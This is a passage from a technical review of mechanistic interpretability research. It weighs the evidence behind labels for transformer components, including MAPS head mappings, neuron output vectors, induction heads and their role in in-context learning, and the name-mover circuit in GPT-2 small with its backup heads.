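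To check the scores against the models' behaviour, they then recorded whether each head's output promoted "London" after prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores and this behaviour was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. It was weaker for some other relations, and it sometimes fell when the heads could attend to the whole prompt instead of only the last word. For a word's last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and for copying names in Pythia 12B from 0.86 to 0.57. A head's behaviour in context can therefore differ from the behaviour predicted from its weights for a single word.

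In a second test they ablated the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured accuracy on that relation, then on control tasks that involve other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Full model | Its heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Control tasks, before and after ablating its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
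| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

The heads for capitals and names were necessary and specific by this measure. The heads for comparatives were less specific, because ablating them also cut accuracy on the control tasks by nearly a third. In the Llama models the damage was often smaller, but it was still greater than in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

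These figures describe groups of up to 150 heads, so they don't justify a label for any single head. The control tasks also favoured the method. Elhelo and Geva chose relations that shared fewer than 15% of their heads with the target, which excluded the tasks whose performance was most likely to drop.

### More name copiers, and more jobs for each

Researchers can also use MAPS to check labels assigned using other methods. In GPT-2 small, it identified all the known name-mover heads as name copiers, and it also identified the heads known to suppress names. In GPT-2 medium, it recovered the known "mover" and "capital" heads. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore both indicate that these heads can perform the functions their labels describe.

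But every one of these heads also implemented other relations. MAPS also found 25 previously unreported heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that perform similar operations. So "name mover" describes the original heads incompletely, and it would fit some heads outside the original circuit equally well.

Incomplete labels may be a particular problem in small models, where researchers found the name movers. Elhelo and Geva sorted their 20 relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL implemented relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. These figures count only the 20 listed relations, so Elhelo and Geva looked for others by having GPT-4o describe the most pronounced mappings of each head in two models. GPT-4o reported a pattern in 60% to 96% of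 heads in the middle and upper layers, including one that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month or month to year. In a human check, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

The biggest omission in MAPS is attention. The label "name mover" implies that a head attends to a particular name and then copies it, but MAPS tests only the copying, so a head could copy any name perfectly and still attend to the wrong one. The method also misses operations that can't be expressed as pairs of tokens, such as those involving position or idioms, and it covers early layers poorly. Its results depend partly on how it is applied. For most models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the token vectors through the model's first MLP, but they skipped this step for Llama 3.1 70B because it made the results worse.

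### What a neuron adds to the prediction

An attention head can write many vectors, depending on what it reads, so it is unsurprising that one head implements several relations. A neuron can only write multiples of a single vector, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

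Their companion study for Anthropic used these output vectors to question the evidence for polysemantic neurons. The "John" neuron, for example, makes the same contribution for the password cracker and the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This estimate is about individual contributions. A neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, so the estimate does not imply that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept.

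The evidence also does not come from weights alone. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to account for later layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they developed a version that mostly discards those positions. A neuron's apparent meaning can therefore depend partly on the lens.

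Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by intervening. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. In the second study, they steered models with output vectors, which worked about as well as trained methods. This is evidence that adding the vector is enough to change behaviour, though the researcher decides when to add it and how strongly.

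### From capacity to use

The "John" neuron also shows that weights can be misread without data. In Llama models, a neuron's activation can be negative because it is the product of two values computed from the input, one of which acts as a gate. This neuron's activation is always negative when the gate is open, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. A researcher who knew only the vector and assumed positive activations would have wrongly concluded that the neuron suppresses "John".

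The weights of the additional name copiers allow them to copy names, but Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that they may not be part of the circuits that earlier studies described. They might work on related tasks instead, or seldom attend to a name at all. Finding out requires running the model on real inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) to trace which neurons a model relied on for particular tasks.

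Even an active component may make no difference to the answer. If one head raises a name's logit by 3 and a suppressing head lowers it by 3, their effects cancel out, although a label based on either head's weights would be correct. Different components can also perform the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Disabling the "John" neuron might therefore leave both answers unchanged.

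## Evidence from training and correlation: induction heads

Researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and check when a component and an ability first appear. If they appear together, the component may be producing the ability. Correlations of this kind supported the ambitious claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from the text in its prompt.

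### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and "Mrs" appears again a few sentences later. If each word is one token, the text has the form A B ... A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a small transformer how two heads in different layers then predict B:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it, which is A. It adds information about A to the residual stream at B's position. Researchers call this a previous-token head.
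2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the information stored at each earlier position about the token before it. B's position matches, because the token before B was also A.
3. The induction head therefore attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit.

None of these steps depends on what A and B are, so the two heads can continue a sequence that never occurred in the training data. The heads must be in different layers, because a head computes its attention from the contents of the two positions it compares, and B's position contains nothing about A until a head in an earlier layer copies that information there.

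*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The result is the same, so "induction head" names a behaviour that at least two mechanisms can produce.

For this reason, and because weights are hard to analyse in large models, Olsson and colleagues defined the label by behaviour. They gave a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token at its earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens matter because a head could continue a familiar phrase without using the earlier occurrence.

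Later studies mostly measure prefix matching alone. For *s* random tokens followed by a repetition, let *A*(*j* → *k*) be the share of its attention that a head at position *j* gives to position *k*. Then:

induction score = [*A*(*s*+1 → 2) + *A*(*s*+2 → 3) + … + *A*(2*s*−1 → *s*)] ÷ (*s* − 1)

In the sequence "k m q k m q", a perfect head would attend from the second "k" to the first "m" and from the second "m" to the first "q". If a head gives these positions 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is the average, 0.8.

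A head can score highly without copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in a one-billion-parameter model suppressed the token they should have promoted. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* found that the score can also miss heads that induction needs.

### From one head's job to a general mechanism

The claim that a head does induction is about one component's behaviour. Olsson and colleagues wanted to support a much broader claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

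The broad claim is true only if induction heads do more than copy exact repetitions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in larger models these heads also match tokens that are merely similar. Suppose a French word is followed by a second one, and the English equivalent of the first appears later in the text. A head that matches by meaning could attend to the second French word and promote its English equivalent, which would amount to translation.

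To measure in-context learning, they used the fact that a model predicts text better when it has more of it to work from:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

A larger difference means the model gained more from the extra 450 tokens. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured this difference in 34 models, the smallest with a single layer and the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

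### A sudden change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) before about 2.5 billion training tokens. By about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it does at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the improvement.

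The predictions that changed also fit the explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred. But they became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". This error is stronger evidence than the improvement, because many mechanisms could make a model better at predicting repeated names, but few would also make it predict "Dursley" in the wrong place.

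Still, a third change could have caused both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might have learned at this point how to combine heads across layers in general. That would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that use several heads, and the timing would look the same whichever of them contributed most to in-context learning. The timing was also coarse for the larger models, because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. And even if induction heads accounted for most in-context learning at the time of the change, other mechanisms could have taken over later without altering the score.

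A stronger test is to move one of the two events and see whether the other moves with it. An attention head compares a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include the key before it:

new key at *j* = *w* × key at *j* + (1 − *w*) × key at *j* − 1

Each head learned its own *w*, between 0 and 1. A single head could now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop the improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

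This makes it unlikely that the two events coincided only because both happen after a certain amount of training. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of induction heads, because the new keys would help any mechanism that uses the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, which leaves open whether large models use other mechanisms too.

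### The other four arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, which is a difference in loss. This happened because some tokens can be predicted from either ordinary knowledge of language or the context. If an ablation damages the ordinary knowledge, the context helps more, so the score can rise while the model gets worse overall.

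"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because heads and MLPs may interact in ways that make their contributions hard to separate. It reports no ablations for the large models, where they would have taken much more compute.

Olsson and colleagues' evidence on large models included three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. All three met the behavioural definition on random tokens, but one mainly copied text, another helped translate between English, French and German, and the third followed an invented rule. In the invented task, each line contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and then a number from 0 to 3 that marked the combination. The third head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the correct combination. These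 examples show that a head can do both induction and something more abstract. However, the researchers selected the heads as illustrations and did not remove them, so the examples can't show how much the model's translation or rule-following depends on such heads.

The remaining two arguments were more general. One was that the known mechanism must help with at least some predictions and could extend naturally from identical tokens to similar ones. The other was that the measurements looked similar in models of all sizes, which would be surprising if the mechanism changed as models got larger.

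Olsson and colleagues graded each argument themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, with the overall grades for the weaker claim that they account for some of it in the last row:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous change in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
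| Change of architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity across sizes | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall, for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
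| Overall, for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

The evidence grades were cautious where later work found problems. For the models people use, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was a correlation, supported by an analogy with much smaller models.

### Two things called in-context learning

One of Olsson and colleagues' results suggests that their in-context learning score is an incomplete measure. After the sudden change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score. The large model predicted tokens better everywhere, but gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues called the constant score strange and offered only a partial explanation.

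Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new question. Larger models are usually much better at this, so a score that barely changes with model size is unlikely to measure it well.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both abilities in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they inserted each head's average output on a task into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how far this restored the correct answer. They used 26 tasks to identify these heads and 19 separate tasks to test the effects of ablation.

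Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, but in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened the difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did. A finding on one measure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Şahin and colleagues found that the original measure had risen abruptly mainly because it included so many repetitions. Nearly a third of the tokens in their training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context, so an induction head could predict them. When the researchers calculated the difference in loss only at positions where such copying could not supply the token, the sudden rise disappeared, even in a normally trained model.

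### Heads that do both jobs

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also depended on which heads they removed. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

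Ablating the top induction heads can therefore remove heads that also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt chose heads to remove by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then removed high-scoring induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than one billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

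The comparison between the two kinds of head was somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for their attention to random tokens, so it is unsurprising that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks. The comparison of induction heads with random heads does not have this problem. However, exclusion leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, and some of those might help because they do induction.

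Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They replaced the outputs of the heads with the highest induction scores by their averages in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In their letter tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as "X H X H" for repetition, and "Bar" if it did not. In a task with words, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit and an animal. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%:

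| Task | Full model | 1% of heads: induction | 1% of heads: random | 3% of heads: induction | 3% of heads: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Ablating only about ten heads, 1% of this model's total, reduced performance on two of the letter tasks to near chance. On standard language tasks, the model benefited little from the examples once its induction heads were ablated.

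Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention that left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. When they did this to the top 3% of heads, accuracy on the three letter tasks fell to between 52% and 59%, nearly as low as when they removed the heads' contributions. Most of what these heads contributed therefore depended on that attention pattern.

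Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors, and when Yin and Steinhardt left those heads in, their ablation results pointed in the same direction as Crosbie and Shutova's. The narrower intervention doesn't settle the matter, because a function-vector head that reads the examples' labels could lose the same information.

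The tasks probably explain part of the difference too. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks, the correct answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words appear in the examples, so a head that finds a similar line and copies its label can solve the problem. Many tasks in the collection that Yin and Steinhardt drew from require an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo" after examples that pair other countries with their capitals. Nobody has run the ablation with exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks in the same models, which would show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

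Part of the trouble may be that "induction head" covers heads that copy different things. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from "concept induction heads", which copy whole words by meaning. Models needed the token-level heads to copy nonsense and the concept-level heads to translate words. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may be an early example of the concept-level kind, since its copying score was only 0.20 despite a prefix-matching score of 0.85.

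### Changing what the model learns to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which later fell, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. This was another inference from timing, and testing it required intervening in training.

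Şahin and colleagues removed most of the training signal for copying. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context, which covered 31.7% of tokens. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the sudden change early in training did not occur.

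Few-shot learning still developed, at about the same point in training as in the normal model. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require the model to come up with its own answer. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the model trained without copying and 20.6% for the normal one. But in some prompts, the correct answer happened to appear among the examples and could be copied. When they excluded those prompts, the model trained without copying did better, scoring 22.1% against the normal model's 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads, which mattered for its answers.

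Ignoring nearly a third of the tokens might have changed the model for other reasons, so the researchers trained a control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model trained without copying. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens were ignored.

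This is much stronger evidence than timing because it separates two events that normally happen together. It shows that few-shot learning on these tasks does not require many strong induction heads to appear suddenly. It can't show that induction is unnecessary, since the training weakened prefix matching without eliminating it. Accuracy was also low on many of the tasks, and the main results come from a single training run per condition, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters had similar outcomes.

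Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite change with a method called Bi-Induct. During training they inserted sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, and gradually reduced their frequency to zero. Other versions reversed the copy or mixed forward and reversed copies. All models of a given size used the same amount of training computation, so the inserted sequences replaced natural text.

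Models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters developed slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but their few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks. Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the signs of a mechanism does not make a model depend on it.

The largest models support this conclusion less strongly than they first appear to, because the model with more induction activity also performed better. At that size, Sabry and Belz counted 12 heads with positive induction scores in the model trained on natural text and six in the best Bi-Induct model. The inserted sequences also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit from induction.

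Sabry and Belz's ablations show more clearly that a head's induction score is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. They removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and measured the change in performance on the 19 tasks. In the 0.13-billion-parameter models, performance fell by 22.6% in the model trained on natural text but by only 4.9% in the one trained with forward copies. At one billion parameters, it fell by 19.5% and 14.5% respectively, compared with 4.0% and 2.6% when random heads were removed. The figures for the smallest models are noisy, since removing random heads from the natural-text model improved its performance by 17%. The induction heads clearly mattered at one billion parameters, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors, so the result does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

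### Ablations on tasks that require copying

Two studies from 2026 tested induction heads on tasks closer to the behaviour in their name. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. Several of the models assigned the highest probability to the word that had come next in the list, as expected from induction heads.

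In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, removing one induction head left this probability at 0.043, and removing 100 left it at 0.014. Removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.069, perhaps because some of those heads normally reduce copying. The comparison with random heads was less clear in the base version of Gemma, where removing 100 induction heads reduced the probability from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads reduced it almost as much, to 0.005.

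Bajaj and colleagues then asked models to repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. With all its heads intact, the instruction-tuned Llama model followed one letter with the correct next letter 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when they removed 50 of its induction heads, and to 90% when they removed 50 random heads. Only the Llama and Qwen models could do the task reliably enough to test. The pattern also had exceptions. For example, removing 100 random heads from the instruction-tuned Qwen model did more damage than removing 100 induction heads.

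In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested a single label more demandingly. He removed only the top induction head from small models and compared the effect with that of removing each of 24 random heads. On an artificial copying task, removing the induction head had a significantly larger effect in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant, although their top heads also had high induction scores. Other induction heads may have continued the sequence without the removed head, or later components may have made up for the loss.

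Saldaña Ulloa also tested whether one of these heads affected an unrelated ability. Pythia-160M predicts real words better than impossible strings of letters, and removing its top induction head barely changed this difference, which went from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte. This is some evidence of specificity, though from one head and one control task. Copying also depended on the MLP block in the same layer. Removing the whole block often did at least as much damage as removing the top head, although an MLP block is a much larger part of the model than one head.

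There is good evidence that particular heads do induction. A behavioural test rules out memorised phrases, researchers have traced the mechanism through the weights of small models, and ablating these heads usually damages copying more than ablating random heads does. In small attention-only models, these heads are also the main mechanism of in-context learning, if that means a falling loss over the course of a text. For few-shot learning in larger models, the evidence now favours function-vector heads as the main mechanism, at least when the answer is not already in the prompt. "Induction head" is therefore a good name for a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, but "in-context learning head" would not be.

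## Evidence from removing components: name-mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to explain a complete behaviour of a language model by removing and replacing its components. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They attributed most of this ability to a circuit of 26 heads, including induction heads and three "name-mover heads" that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. There is good evidence that the name-mover heads copy names, but removing all three hardly affects the model's preference for "Mary".

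### The behaviour and its measure

To complete the sentence, it is enough to find the names in it, discard the one that occurs twice and write the one that remains. Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 small does this by comparing the logits of the two names:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one. The model gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

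A head that promotes all names equally doesn't change the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the measure partly for this reason, since such a head doesn't help the model choose between names. But the measure misses every error except preferring the wrong name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 similar sentences and counted an answer as correct only if the first word generated was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the sentences. It failed 93% of the time when the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for other objects. Perhaps it was starting a phrase such as "the keys to the car", an error that might leave the logit difference unchanged. Labels that rest on this measure therefore describe how the model chooses between two names,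 but not why it produces a name at all.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They didn't set the output to zero because later components may rely on a head's usual level of output. The average keeps whatever is the same in all these sentences, such as that the head is writing some name, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. An average over the original sentences would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They computed a separate average for each template to preserve the sentence's grammar.

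An ablation shows the effect of losing a head after everything later in the model has reacted to the loss. To find the heads that act on the output directly, Wang and colleagues developed a more selective method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, taking one head's output from the three-name run and holding every other head at its original value.
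3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Since the other heads are held fixed, the change reaches the output only directly or through MLPs. The same method can also test whether one head influences another. The researcher records the second head's changed query in step 2, inserts it into a fresh run, and recomputes everything after it.

Only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Patching three of them greatly reduced it, and Wang and colleagues called these name-mover heads. Patching two others increased it, so they called those "negative name-mover heads", a name that later researchers replaced.

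### The case for the label

A direct effect shows that a head matters to the answer, but a head could promote "Mary" in several ways. Wang and colleagues proposed that the three heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to.

From the last word of the sentence, the heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention, which fits the first half of this description. To test the second half, the researchers compared attention with output in 500 sentences. The more attention a head gave to either name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

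These results could still depend on the particular sentences, so they also tested copying through the weights. They took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Elhelo and Geva later analyzed the weights and also found that these heads copy names, although they found other relations in the heads too.

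The name-mover heads depend on other heads to determine which name is correct. Wang and colleagues used path patching again to find what influences the name-mover heads' queries, and identified four "S-inhibition heads" (S for the subject, "John") that steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". These four get their information from earlier heads, which detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Two of those earlier heads are induction heads, which in this circuit supply the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the token that came after it.

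The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences that reversed one signal or both. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *p* + 0.99 × *t*

Here *p* is the position signal and *t* is the name signal. Each is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 0 if the name is unrelated. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, because the name movers then attended to "John" and copied it. "Name mover" is a better label than "indirect-object head" because the heads also copy the wrong name when other heads direct their attention to it.

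The explanation also predicted that repeating "Mary" would make the model err more often, since the model is supposed to find the answer by discarding the repeated name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

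### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

These experiments support labels for individual heads. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model, and *C* the circuit running alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, meaning the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

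Faithfulness can't reveal whether something is missing. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect score. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same set of heads *K* is missing from both:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

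If *K* is the circuit the researcher found, removing *K* leaves no components in the explanation, but the model still answers correctly because it has the other circuit.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head *v*, there must be some set *K* whose removal leaves *v* with a noticeable effect:

minimality = |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

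Removing *K* first allows a head to count even if similar heads normally hide its contribution. Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup heads (described below) and the negative name movers:

| Criterion | Full circuit | Simpler circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: gap from the model | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness: random sets and whole classes of heads | Small | Large |
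| Incompleteness: worst sets found by search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |
| Minimality | At least 1% of the original logit difference for every head | Not reported |

The simpler circuit was more faithful, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. The full circuit passed the easier completeness tests but failed the hardest one, in which a search chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. For some of the resulting sets, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why the sets mattered. The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads had contributions close to the 1% minimum. None of the three criteria covers the MLPs, which the researchers left in place throughout.

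### The name movers' missing necessity

To check for heads they had overlooked that did the same job, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so the three heads' combined necessity was 0.05. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had made small contributions became the main ones promoting "Mary". They called the eight strongest "backup name-mover heads". One of the negative name movers also began to support the correct name.

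The two methods give different results because path patching holds other heads at their original values, whereas ablation lets them change in response. Path patching measures what the name movers contribute in the intact model, and ablation measures how well the model performs without them. The label describes what the heads do in the intact model, so a low necessity score does not refute it, as in Cummins's example of the two kidneys. The low score does refute the stronger claim that the model can't complete the sentence without these heads.

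If the backup heads take over, removing them as well should do much more damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that it does. Removing the name movers alone reduced the logit difference by 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the backup heads too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

This creates a problem for any search that removes one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, both in its activation and in the effect of removing it. Their solution is to measure how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone:

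growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by growth identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. As a matched control, removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The 0.94 somewhat overstates how well the ranking works, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the backups by their behaviour after the name movers were removed. A better test removed the name movers while holding the heads Gong and colleagues had selected at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, which shows that changes in those heads had been sustaining it.

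The label "backup" describes the eight heads' role in this type of sentence, but some of them are name movers elsewhere. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and the other two favoured one or other mention of "John". Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that backup heads also move names in ordinary text while the main heads are intact.

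### How much of the damage later components repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

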